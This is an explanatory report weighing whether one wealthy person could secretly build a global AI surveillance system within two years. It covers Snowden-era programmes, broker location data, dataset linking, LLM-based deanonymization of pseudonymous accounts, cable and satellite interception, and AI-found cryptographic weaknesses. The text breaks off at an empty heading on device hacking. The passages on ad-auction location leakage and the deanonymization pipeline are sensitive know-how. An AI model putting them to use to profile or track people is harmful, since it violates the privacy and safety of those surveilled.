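# Could a wealthy individual secretly build a global AI surveillance system within one to two years?

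## What the question asks

The question is whether one very rich person, without government backing, could secretly build an AI system within one to two years that monitors the world's communications or combines them into usable knowledge. Mass surveillance is the gathering of information about whole populations rather than named suspects. States have done most of it, because it took large staffs and access to telephone exchanges and undersea cables. The question arises now because companies hold detailed records on billions of people, AI systems can read text and transcribe speech faster than any workforce, and a few individuals own more than most governments spend in a year.

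Similar systems appear in fiction. In *The Dark Knight* (2008), the billionaire Bruce Wayne turns a city's phones into a tracking system. In the television series *Person of Interest*, which began in 2011, an AI called the Machine follows everyone in America. Jonathan Nolan, a writer of both, says in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* that much of the Machine came from Total Information Awareness, a real US government programme. People on online forums have debated a related question, mostly whether near-total surveillance is coming regardless of who builds it.

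### Who, how secretly, how widely, how fast

A "wealthy individual" here is a private person with a fortune above roughly $50 billion, who may own companies but holds no public office and acts for no state. Altrata, a firm that tracks the very rich, counted 29 such people, according to Fortune (2026). The bank UBS separately counted just over 3,300 billionaires in total, according to Associated Press' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026). InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Forbes list for 1 December, puts Elon Musk's fortune at $890 billion, Jeff Bezos's at $377 billion and tenth-placed Larry Ellison's at $150 billion.

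Most of this wealth can't be spent right away. Stakes in companies make up 73 percent of the average billionaire's assets, according to Wealth Professional's *Billionaire cohort and wealth at new highs, but what's in their portfolios?*, and their value can change sharply. Musk had about $813 billion before his rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to an estimate in CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. His fortune then peaked at $1.33 trillion and fell to $684 billion by the start of August, according to Dina (2026), *Musk said money doesn't matter*.

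Rules also restrict share sales. In SpaceX's share-sale filing, Musk agrees not to sell, lend or pledge his shares in the company for 366 days, with some exceptions, unless the bank Goldman Sachs consents. After a lock-up like this, a US securities regulation, Rule 144, still limits insiders. In any three months they may sell up to the greater of 1 percent of the outstanding shares of the class or one average week's trading volume, and they must file a notice. At a company with $1 trillion of such shares, 1 percent is $10 billion a quarter, so the cap still allows very large sales. The notice matters more because anyone can read it. In 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares, and reporters followed each sale through the public filings.

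A wealthy individual could raise between a few billion and a few tens of billions of dollars over two years, though only the richest handful could reach the upper end. This estimate assumes that lenders and markets cooperate. Filings would show that a founder was raising cash, but not necessarily why.

A project can be covert in two ways. Outsiders may not know that it exists, as with a hall of servers that nobody connects with the person who paid for it. Or they may know of the company or the building but not what it is really for. For example, an AI firm with real customers could use part of its computing for something it never tells them about. Someone whose companies reporters already watch would more naturally try to hide a project's purpose than its existence, so this report counts a project with a hidden purpose as covert. Until the system works, that purpose must stay hidden from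 everyone outside the project, including regulators, journalists, security researchers, intelligence agencies and the person's own uninvolved employees.

A surveillance system counts as global here if it covers large numbers of people on every inhabited continent. It does not have to cover everyone. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated that about six billion people were online in 2025 and more than two billion were offline. A system that collected detailed information about Americans but little about anyone else would not qualify.

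The "one to two years" run from the day the person starts spending to the day the system answers questions reliably enough to act on. Companies the person already owns provide a head start, but time spent buying others counts toward the limit. Musk's purchase of Twitter took about six months from offer to completion, and it happened in public.

### Content, metadata and encryption

Content is what people said, and metadata is who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. Metadata can reveal a lot on its own. For example, a phone record might show that a politician called a cancer clinic four times in one week, for half an hour each time. Metadata also comes in rows and columns, which computers have been able to sort for decades, while content comes as slang, jokes, typos, voice notes and half-finished sentences in thousands of languages.

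Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ordinarily, a message travels encrypted from the phone to the company's server, where the company holds a key and can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it delivers. It still sees a good deal of metadata, because it has to know where to deliver each message.

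### Three versions of the system

These distinctions split the question into three projects of very different difficulty. All three require synthesis, which means combining many separate records into summaries, profiles, links between people and answers to questions. Collecting data that nobody can query would not count as success for any of them.

The weakest version is an open-data system, which uses AI to combine public, scraped and purchased data about people worldwide. Such a system might hold social media posts, company registers, court records, news archives and phone locations bought from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such data. Its operator could ask which officials in a certain ministry have been spending time near a certain mining company's offices, and get back names, dates and the supporting records. The system does not read private messages. It succeeds if it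 can profile most adult internet users in most countries accurately enough for the operator to act on the results, and can answer questions that span many profiles.

In an owner's system, the owner of a communications service secretly uses AI to analyse what passes through it. For example, a small trusted team at a social network might copy users' direct messages to a separate set of computers, where a language model summarises them and keeps a file on each user. One shareholder can control a communications service, an AI developer and a large stock of computers. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk has 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX, which after two mergers contains both the AI developer xAI and the former Twitter. SpaceX also rents out computing power to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Musk's shareholding is not evidence that he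 has built such a system. An owner's system covers only the owner's service, and it succeeds if it analyses most of the readable messages and the metadata there without the users or most of the staff finding out.

To count as a success, the universal system must obtain the readable content of more than half of the world's private messages and calls, across competing carriers and including those with end-to-end encryption. Metadata alone would not be enough. Such a system could report what a shopkeeper in Lagos wrote to suppliers on an app last Tuesday, and what a retired teacher in Osaka told a sister on a landline that day. People who worry about one person "watching everything" usually have this version in mind, and such a broad claim requires a high threshold.

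### What two governments had in 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied from the agency. The documents described bulk collection by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, in enough detail to show what global surveillance requires, so they provide a benchmark for the system in question.

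The programmes got their data in different ways. A secret court order, published by *The Guardian*, required the phone company Verizon to hand over the metadata of its customers' calls every day. Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA obtained emails, chats, stored files and other content from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. PRISM worked from lists of chosen accounts, and a slide published in *The Washington Post* showed 117,675 active targets on one day in April 2013. GCHQ's Tempora was much less selective, copying traffic from fibre-optic cables where they come ashore in Britain. *The Guardian* reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables, could process at least 46 at a time, and handled 600 million "telephone events" a day, keeping content for three days and metadata for thirty. Analysts searched this kind of data with XKeyscore,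 an NSA tool that stored at least 41 billion records in one thirty-day period of 2012.

The leaked US intelligence budget for 2013 gave the NSA $10.8 billion and about 35,000 people, including the armed forces' code-breaking units. GCHQ had about 6,000 staff and shared roughly £2 billion a year with Britain's two other intelligence agencies. The NSA was also finishing a data centre in Utah that cost about $1.5 billion. Engineers who studied its floor plans for *Forbes* estimated that it could hold 3 to 12 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

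Even with all this, neither agency read most of the world's messages. The NSA stated in August 2013 that it "touched" 1.6 percent of daily internet traffic and selected 0.025 percent of that for review. The agency put total traffic at 1,826 million gigabytes a day, so it selected about 7,300 gigabytes a day. The percentages probably understate the agency's reach, since video and downloads make up most internet traffic and written messages take up very little. But a universal system, as defined above, would go beyond anything in the Snowden documents.

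### Why AI changed the question

Law and policy account for some of that restraint, and so does labour, because no agency could hire enough analysts to review data collected on Tempora's scale. By *The Guardian*'s figures, 300 analysts from GCHQ and 250 from the NSA worked on the programme's output, which comes to more than a million telephone events per analyst per day.

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) starts from this shortage of listeners. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one who spies on you bugs your home or taps your phone and reports what you said. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance cheap long ago, because they produce records automatically and storage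 costs little. Those records also let an investigator find out where somebody was last year without having suspected them at the time. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Shortcuts such as scanning posts for forbidden words were crude and easy to dodge.

Language models can analyse the conversations a surveillance system collects. Schneier describes asking one to sort millions of conversations by topic, or to check whether anybody told person A to do what A did. It could also map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing how those instructions are passed on. He conceded that in 2023 the tools missed important things and got others wrong, but human analysts do too, and they can't be copied a million times. The models have become far more capable since, and the price of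 running them over the world's text can now be calculated.

Schneier's argument is strong for people who already have access to conversations. He expects governments and large technology companies to do the spying, and both have that access. Someone with no platform or wiretap gains nothing from AI that summarises phone calls, because they have no calls to give it. AI removes most of the need for analysts, but access is about as hard to get as it was in 2013.

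### What money can replace

A very rich person could match much of what intelligence agencies had in 2013. The largest fortunes could cover the NSA's entire 2013 budget for a year or two, and only part of that budget went to bulk collection. The person could buy storage and computers, use AI in place of analysts, and recruit engineers with high enough salaries. However, those engineers would not face the criminal penalties that keep most intelligence staff quiet.

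A wealthy individual would lack the NSA's legal power to compel companies to hand over data. PRISM cost the NSA only about $20 million a year because US surveillance law obliged companies to produce the data, and their own engineers did much of the work. When Yahoo resisted an earlier version of the law in 2008, the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The government could also compel secrecy, as it did with the Verizon order, which forbade the company to tell anyone about it. The NSA did pay telecoms companies for access to their networks, $278 million in 2013 according to *The Washington Post*, but those companies had legal cover for cooperating. A company that took a private person's money for the same service would risk prosecution, as would every employee who knew.

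Owning a company is the closest thing to compulsion that money can buy. An owner can give orders inside the company without going to court, which is why the list includes the owner's system. But no individual could buy enough companies to build the universal system. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, are each worth more than anyone's entire fortune, and together they carry only part of the world's messages.

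Money also does little to speed up this kind of work. According to NSA slides, Microsoft joined PRISM in September 2007 and Apple in October 2012, so signing up nine companies took five years, even with legal backing. *The Guardian* reported that GCHQ also spent about five years attaching its probes to the cables.

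## Data that can be bought or gathered from open sources

A surveillance system built on open data doesn't need the power to compel companies, because its data is public or for sale. Phone location data is the most revealing, since it can show where somebody sleeps, works, prays and sees a doctor. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle says that abilities once associated with the NSA or CIA are "capabilities you can now just buy". That is true of some of them, but the data covers far fewer people than its sellers claim.

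### How an advert becomes a location record

Many free apps sell advertising space through automated auctions, called real-time bidding, which run each time somebody opens a screen with an advert on it. EFF (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, explains how these auctions leak data. With a weather app, for example, it happens like this:

1. The user lets the app see the phone's location to get a local forecast. The app contains code from an advertising company, and that code gets the same access.
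2. When the user opens the app, the code sends the advertising company the phone's coordinates, its model, the app's name and the phone's advertising ID. Apple and Google give each phone this ID so that advertisers can recognise it from one app to the next.
3. The advertising company puts these details into a "bid request" and sends it to as many as thousands of possible advertisers.
4. The advertisers' computers bid within a fraction of a second, and the highest bidder's advert appears.
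5. The losing bidders can keep the data too. A data broker that joins the auctions can store the requests, sort them by advertising ID and end up with a dated trail of places for each phone.

Brokers can also skip the auctions and pay developers to put the broker's own code in their apps.

Developers may not know that their apps pass on users' location. In a second investigation, EFF (2026) found four advertising toolkits that do so by default once the user has given the app access to location. InMobi, which makes one of them, claims to reach more than 2 billion users in over 150 countries. EFF also recorded a QR-code scanner with more than 50 million downloads sending exact coordinates to BidMachine, another of the four, without first asking the user. An app with permission to use precise location can usually place a phone within about 50 metres, and sometimes within 3 metres.

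### How many phones the data covers

The most reliable numbers come from a case that the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought against Mobilewalla, a broker that took most of its data from these auctions. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* cites the company's own estimates that it collected 77 million advertising IDs with a location attached in 2018 and 273 million in 2019. The company advertised data from 2.2 billion devices in more than 40 countries, so even in 2019 it had locations for only about one in eight of them. For many of the others it had less detailed data, such as which apps the phone used. The number of people is lower still, because people replace their phones and some carry two.

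Other sellers' claims probably need a similar discount. Gravy Analytics, another broker, claimed to process signals from about a billion devices a day, according to the FTC. Webloc, a tool that lets police and intelligence agencies search phone locations, covered 500 million devices in 2021, according to a reseller's proposal described in *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The proposal counted any device that appeared at least once in a month, but one appearance a month isn't enough to track a person's movements. Citizen Lab could not establish Webloc's current coverage.

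Journalists have asked data brokers for free samples of location data to see what they sell. *Europe's Data Broker Problem Threatens U.S. National Security* (Sherman, 2025) describes one sample with 3.6 billion locations from up to 11 million devices over a month, or about 11 locations per device per day. Other samples are much thinner. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* reports that the German news site netzpolitik.org and its partners obtained 278 million locations from Belgium. About 2,000 of these were inside the European Commission's headquarters and came from 264 devices, which is fewer than eight per device over several weeks. The reporters still used the data to find the home addresses of five current or former EU staff, three in senior positions.

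Many iPhones are missing from this data. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask users for permission before reading the advertising ID, and 96 percent of US users refused, according to EFF. Without the ID, brokers struggle to connect one sighting of a phone to the next. They can estimate the phone's city from its internet address, but that is too coarse to show where a person went. This is a serious gap if the operator cares most about ministers and executives, many of whom carry iPhones.

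The data is cheap for a billionaire. Citizen Lab found that US immigration enforcement agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for a year of Webloc and a companion tool, while a sheriff's office in Arizona paid around $90,000. These prices cover only the right to search the data. Raw data for the whole world would cost more, but probably only tens of millions of dollars a year, judging by how freely brokers hand out samples covering whole countries.

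Brokers also sell files on households. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reports that consumers who requested their own files from a major broker found entries on their weight, their drinking and their likelihood of getting a mammogram. Buyers included Disney, General Motors, insurers and banks. Many such entries are guesses. PhillyVoice's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes brokers combining clinic visits with other records to infer a patient's condition, then selling the result to companies that market unproven treatments. Files this detailed exist mainly for Americans.

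### Public posts and websites

Much of the public web is available for free. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an archive of web pages and adds a couple of billion pages in a typical month. Company registers, court records and news archives are also open in many countries, though each has its own format and some charge per document.

Social media is harder to collect. Facebook shows most personal posts only to friends or logged-in users, while posts on X, Reddit and TikTok are public unless the user chooses otherwise. All of these companies limit automated copying, and some sell access. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, which gives a rough idea of what one large platform's data costs.

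Some companies sell data collection as a service. Tangles, the companion tool to Webloc, searches Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit, Russia's VK, China's Weibo and public Telegram groups, and maps who interacts with whom. Citizen Lab notes that Tangles can also search for people by their photos.

The widest collection of this kind was made in 2025, when researchers at the University of Vienna ran billions of possible phone numbers through WhatsApp's contact lookup and found 3.5 billion accounts. More than half had a public profile photo. The researchers got no messages and, for most accounts, no name, but a list of working phone numbers is useful for linking other datasets. WhatsApp has since restricted such lookups.

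### Leaks, traffic records, satellites and cameras

Leaked databases often supply the missing names. In 2021 somebody posted the details of 533 million Facebook users from 106 countries online for free, including their phone numbers and, for some, birth dates and email addresses. The data was already about two years old. Old leaks stay useful because people rarely change their names or phone numbers, but they reveal little about what somebody is doing now. Using stolen data is also a crime in many countries, so employees who handled it would have good reason to fear prosecution.

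Companies that help protect networks sell records of which internet addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not what the data contained. In 2022 the technology site Motherboard reported that US military agencies had paid at least $3.5 million for a tool from one such company, Team Cymru. The tool drew on more than 550 collection points around the world and took in at least 100 billion records a day. The records identify machines, not people, and thousands of mobile users can share one address. To work out who was behind the traffic, an operator would need other data, such as advertising records that contain both an internet address and an advertising ID.

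Satellite images add little information about individuals. The American company Planet photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day, but each pixel is about three metres across. The sharpest images widely on sale have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so a person seen from above fills only a few pixels. The images are more useful for studying companies, because buyers can count lorries at a factory or watch a mine expand.

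Cameras could reveal more, but most of their footage isn't for sale. Traffic and tourist webcams are public but cover only a tiny share of streets. Shops, landlords and police run most of the others, and networks that read number plates mainly serve police and businesses. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) points out that London is full of cameras whose recordings nobody watches. AI could watch them all, but only for someone who has the recordings. Similarly, face-search engines such as Clearview AI's can name a face only if the operator has an image of it.

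### How joining datasets identifies people

Location data can be traced to individuals even though, as brokers often point out, it contains no names. Reporters from RTÉ (2025), the Irish national broadcaster, posed as the founders of a new marketing firm, and a broker gave them two weeks of movements from 64,000 phones for free. The sample was equivalent to about 1 percent of Ireland's population, though the full product may cover more. The reporters looked for phones that had entered prisons, military bases or the parliament building, then followed them back to residential addresses. One phone belonged to a parliamentary employee, who confirmed that its record of supermarket trips, weekend outings and journeys to work was accurate.

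A buyer can find the name behind a home address wherever property or voter records are open. They may not need to look it up, because some brokers sell data linking advertising IDs to names. The FTC says that Mobilewalla bought phone numbers attached to advertising IDs. Two datasets can be linked through a single shared detail, so a phone number can lead to a record in a leaked database. That record may contain an email address, which may lead to an old forum account.

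In a 2013 study of mobile phone records, four places and times were enough to distinguish 95 percent of people from everyone else in the data. Those four points do not reveal a person's name by themselves, but a second dataset that links a name to the same places and times will usually match only one person.

Joining datasets also introduces mistakes. Two phones that spend the night at the same address could belong to a couple, to neighbours in a block of flats or to one person with a work phone. The locations themselves may be wrong, and their origin can be hard to establish. *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel* (Cox and Mehrotra, 2025) describes a Florida broker that named a Lithuanian firm as its source, but the firm denied any involvement. Citizen Lab argues that bad data hardly matters to an agency looking for one person, as long as the data includes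 that person's phone. It matters much more to a system meant to profile everyone, because each wrong match puts one person's movements in another person's file.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts with language models

Many people post under a made-up name and never link the account to a phone number that later leaks. Their posts can still reveal who they are if they mention a city, a profession, a former employer and an unusual hobby. Skilled investigators have long been able to identify people from such details, but it took them hours per person.

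Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their online posts. They used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a billion accounts would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, though the researchers also built a cheaper method for large databases.

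This method has four steps. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which makes it quick to find the most similar ones among thousands or millions. A stronger model reads the closest candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score, and the operator ignores any match below a chosen score.

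The choice of score trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people it finds. In the largest test across two sites, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of them, while an older method without language models found 0.1 percent.

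The system matched fewer people when they had revealed less. In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and smaller ones, kept only their opinions of films, and had the system match the two halves. At 90 percent precision, it matched 8.5 percent of all users, but 48.1 percent of those who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places. In a third test, the researchers divided users' comments into two periods a year apart, and the system matched about a third of the users at 99 percent precision.

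In those tests the right person was always among the candidates. In reality, an account's owner may not be in the database at all, and the system can then only abstain or be wrong. The researchers give a formula for the effect:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the database. Of those accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share W to the wrong person. F is the share of the remaining accounts for which it names somebody anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that T is 50 percent, W is 3 percent and F is 2 percent. If every owner is in the database, 94 percent of the matches are right. This drops to 70 percent if one owner in ten is there, and to 20 percent if one in a hundred is. An operator can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. When Lermen and colleagues simulated a case where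 one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system still found about 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it reported were right.

The recall figures are probably too high for ordinary users. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and their posts may reveal more about them even after direct identifiers are removed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also apply to other accounts. That is less certain for people who write in languages other than English or come from places with few public records, since the tests used mostly English-language sites. However, the models tested are now about a year old, and in several tests more reasoning produced more correct matches. Someone who writes hundreds of posts under one pseudonym is already quite exposed, much more so than someone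 who occasionally posts about football.

### Who is missing

Mobilewalla's highest yearly count of devices with location data was 273 million, equal to less than 5 percent of the six billion people online. Even a billion devices would equal only about a sixth of that number. Adding public posts, leaks and broker files would probably give an operator detailed profiles of 300 million to a billion people. For perhaps two or three billion more, the system might hold a phone number, a photo or a few old records.

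Coverage from purchased and open data is best in the United States, where brokers sell the most and many public records are open. It is reasonable in much of Europe and Latin America. China has about 1.1 billion internet users, but they mostly use Chinese apps and advertising systems, so a foreign buyer would find little beyond public posts. In low-income countries, only about a quarter of people are online, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and many of those share phones or buy mobile data in small amounts, so they leave few records.

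Older people tend to use fewer apps and post less, so there is usually less data on them. Privacy laws restrict the use of children's data in advertising, but EFF found that the four toolkits it examined don't apply these restrictions unless the developer turns them on. People of any age can refuse location access and post nothing.

Purchased and open-source data would not include emails, calls, direct messages or closed groups, and the system would rarely show who contacted whom. It could infer some relationships from phones that are repeatedly in the same places, as Webloc already does, but it would find no link between two people who only ever talk by phone.

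Such a system would still count as global, but it would probably fail the harder test of profiling most adult internet users in most countries.

### How long it would take and who would notice

A new private buyer could probably get useful location data within three months and assemble most of the rest within a year. A broker offered RTÉ's fake company, which had no track record, a constantly updated feed with a delay of one to three days. The buyer could also get historical data immediately, as Webloc comes with three years of past locations and Mobilewalla advertised more than five. Collecting directly from the auctions takes longer, though Mobilewalla's yearly count more than tripled between 2018 and 2019. The slowest jobs would be negotiating with social media companies, gathering registers country by country and correcting errors in how the datasets are linked.

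Brokers might not ask a customer what the data was for. EFF reports that a Catholic group bought location data from gay dating apps to try to expose gay priests. According to the FTC, one Mobilewalla client used its data to find nurses to poach from a competitor, and another proposed tracing where people involved in a private lawsuit had been over the previous two years. Sherman warns that hostile states could buy Europeans' data through front companies, and a billionaire could do the same. But a customer who asked every large broker for raw data on every country would attract attention that RTÉ's reporters did not.

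Social media companies watch for data collection more closely than advertising exchanges do. Meta, which owns Facebook, banned the maker of Tangles in 2021 after finding that its customers had used accounts to trick their way into closed groups. Platforms also look for unusual volumes of automated traffic, so they would probably notice someone copying a large share of their public posts, though they might not learn who was paying for it. Advertising exchanges' terms forbade what Mobilewalla was doing, but the company kept collecting data until news outlets exposed it in 2022. In January 2025, the FTC finalised an order banning the company from the practice.

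Exposure of a supplier can also cut off the data. RTÉ reported that officers from Ireland's data protection regulator entered a company's office in Dublin within a week of its broadcast. The broker then suspended its Irish location services for at least 28 days, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Further Update from the DPC regarding RTÉ's Prime Time Investigation* (2025). The buyer would therefore need several suppliers, and each would hold contracts and payment records. Brokers are not good at protecting their own files. Hackers broke into Gravy Analytics in 2025, and the stolen data included the names of thousands of apps that may have supplied its data. A similar breach could reveal a broker's customers.

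## Private messages and calls

A universal system most needs what people write and say to each other in private, and nobody sells that data. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points out that AI firms and cloud providers now supply the processing power whose scarcity once limited mass surveillance, so the success of a universal system depends on access to the messages.

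A private individual could try to tap the networks, break the encryption, hack the devices at either end or own the messaging service. Whichever method they chose would have to work on WhatsApp, because a system that couldn't read WhatsApp would struggle to reach half of the world's private messages. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, uses end-to-end encryption, and was already delivering about 100 billion messages a day in 2020.

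### Tapping cables and networks

Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that moves between continents. When GCHQ tapped them in the early 2010s, much of the data was readable, but most of what they carry now is not. By Google's count, the share of pages opened in its Chrome browser that use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. Google said in 2025 that the share had barely changed since.

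WhatsApp, Signal, Apple's iMessage and personal chats on Facebook Messenger use end-to-end encryption by default. WeChat, ordinary Telegram chats and most email do not, but their messages are usually encrypted on the way to the company, so someone tapping a cable can't read them either.

An eavesdropper can still see which internet addresses are exchanging data, when and how much, and often the name of the website. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted data could reveal whether somebody was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. Several AI companies then changed their services to disguise these patterns in size and timing. A cable tap reveals less about messaging apps than a phone bill reveals about calls. Messages pass through the company's servers, so the eavesdropper sees that two people both used WhatsApp but not that they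 wrote to each other.

Getting to the cables is also hard for a private person, who can't compel companies to help as GCHQ could. They would have to corrupt staff at coastal landing stations in dozens of countries, and any of those people could go to the police. The volume of data is also a problem. Google's Dunant cable, between the United States and France, can carry 250 terabits per second. At full capacity, that one cable would fill the NSA's Utah data centre in one to five days, based on the *Forbes* estimate of the centre's storage capacity. Google and Meta own or part-own many cables, but other companies' traffic on those cables is encrypted too.

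Some satellite links have no encryption. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Maryland spent three years using about $800 of ordinary rooftop equipment to listen to geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. They reported in October 2025 that roughly half of the signals they examined carried unencrypted data. In nine hours they picked up the phone numbers of more than 2,700 T-Mobile customers, along with some of their calls and texts, because the company was using satellites to connect remote phone masts. Receiving a satellite signal leaves no trace, so this is the one kind of interception that a private person could do cheaply and with little risk of detection. But these satellites mostly serve remote areas, ships, aircraft and scattered company sites, which produce a tiny share of the world's messages. T-Mobile and several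 other companies also added encryption after the researchers warned them.

The signalling that phone networks use to find each other's customers and route calls and texts across borders has a different weakness. SS7, an old signalling system still in wide use, accepts most requests from any network connected to it. Someone with access can locate a phone on another continent and sometimes redirect its calls and texts. Private companies already sell this ability. In October 2025 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports described an archive from one of them, First Wap, that covered more than 14,000 phone numbers and people in over 160 countries.

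First Wap's reach was global, but 14,000 phone numbers is about one for every 400,000 people online. Tracking billions of phones this way would require a huge number of requests, and many operators now screen for suspicious ones. Redirecting a person's calls also doesn't reveal their WhatsApp messages.

### Breaking encryption

Most encrypted services combine two kinds of cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets two devices agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper watches, and symmetric cryptography then scrambles the messages with that key. Public-key systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. Most messaging apps use elliptic-curve systems, which rely on a different problem. Anyone who could reverse the calculation could get the key and read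 the messages.

In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) considers public-key systems the easier target for AI because they consist of fairly clean mathematics. Symmetric ciphers are deliberately messier, with less structure to exploit. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, worries about both kinds. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) is more optimistic than Green because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their systems.

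Quantum computers could break today's public-key systems in principle. A Google researcher estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, could break a standard RSA key in under a week. No such computer exists, and one could be years away, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such a computer, is already available. US government agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum keys by 2030 and finish the transition by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

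AI is the less predictable threat. Moxie Marlinspike created Signal and designed the encryption protocol that WhatsApp also uses. Asked in Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, published in November 2026, whether AI's advances in mathematics would break cryptography, Marlinspike answered, "I don't know." Cryptography depends on problems that people find hard, and AI may be better at them than people are. Marlinspike took some comfort from hearing that only dozens of mathematicians had worked on some of the problems AI had recently solved, since more people have probably spent longer on the ones behind encryption. In a later post, which Schneier quotes, Marlinspike added that AI often succeeds by connecting distant specialities. Factoring may offer few overlooked connections, because many mathematicians know the problem and would recognise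 a useful idea from another field.

Two sets of AI findings became public within days of that interview, and many people online confused them. The first, which Anthropic published on 30 November, was an attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It concerns how quickly the difficulty of breaking these systems grows as they get larger. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), finds that using the attack against the current standards would require a large quantum computer and far more work than older methods. It would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations; for comparison, the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, remains confident in them.

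The second set is more worrying and still mostly secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected systems.

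Outsiders have had to guess from the NSA's advice how weak current encryption is. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already preferred larger curves and the agency might have given the same advice without any new attack. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, is broken. But cryptographers call a system broken as soon as an attack works faster than the system's design should allow, even if the attack is still impractical. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of any encryption in use, according to *An AI-found attack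 on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026).

Marlinspike's answer therefore needs only a small update. AI can find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but only a few people know how serious those weaknesses are.

Signal and WhatsApp long used a 256-bit elliptic curve by default, according to Wang (2026) in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* If a practical attack on such curves exists, the billionaire would still need the method. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, and that both companies and Google have paused their codebreaking research. But someone who owned an AI developer might find the same weakness independently.

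Cost would also be a problem, because each WhatsApp conversation has its own keys, and the app keeps replacing them as people reply. If each key cost a dollar to break, breaking one a day for each of three billion users would cost $3 billion a day. A much cheaper attack would solve this problem, but the operator would still have to capture the encrypted messages and would face all the difficulties of tapping cables.

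Companies are also replacing the vulnerable systems. Signal and iMessage already use post-quantum encryption alongside elliptic curves. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had similar protection. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. A secret break might therefore lose much of its value before a two-year project ended, although it could still decrypt older traffic that somebody had recorded.

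### Hacking the devices

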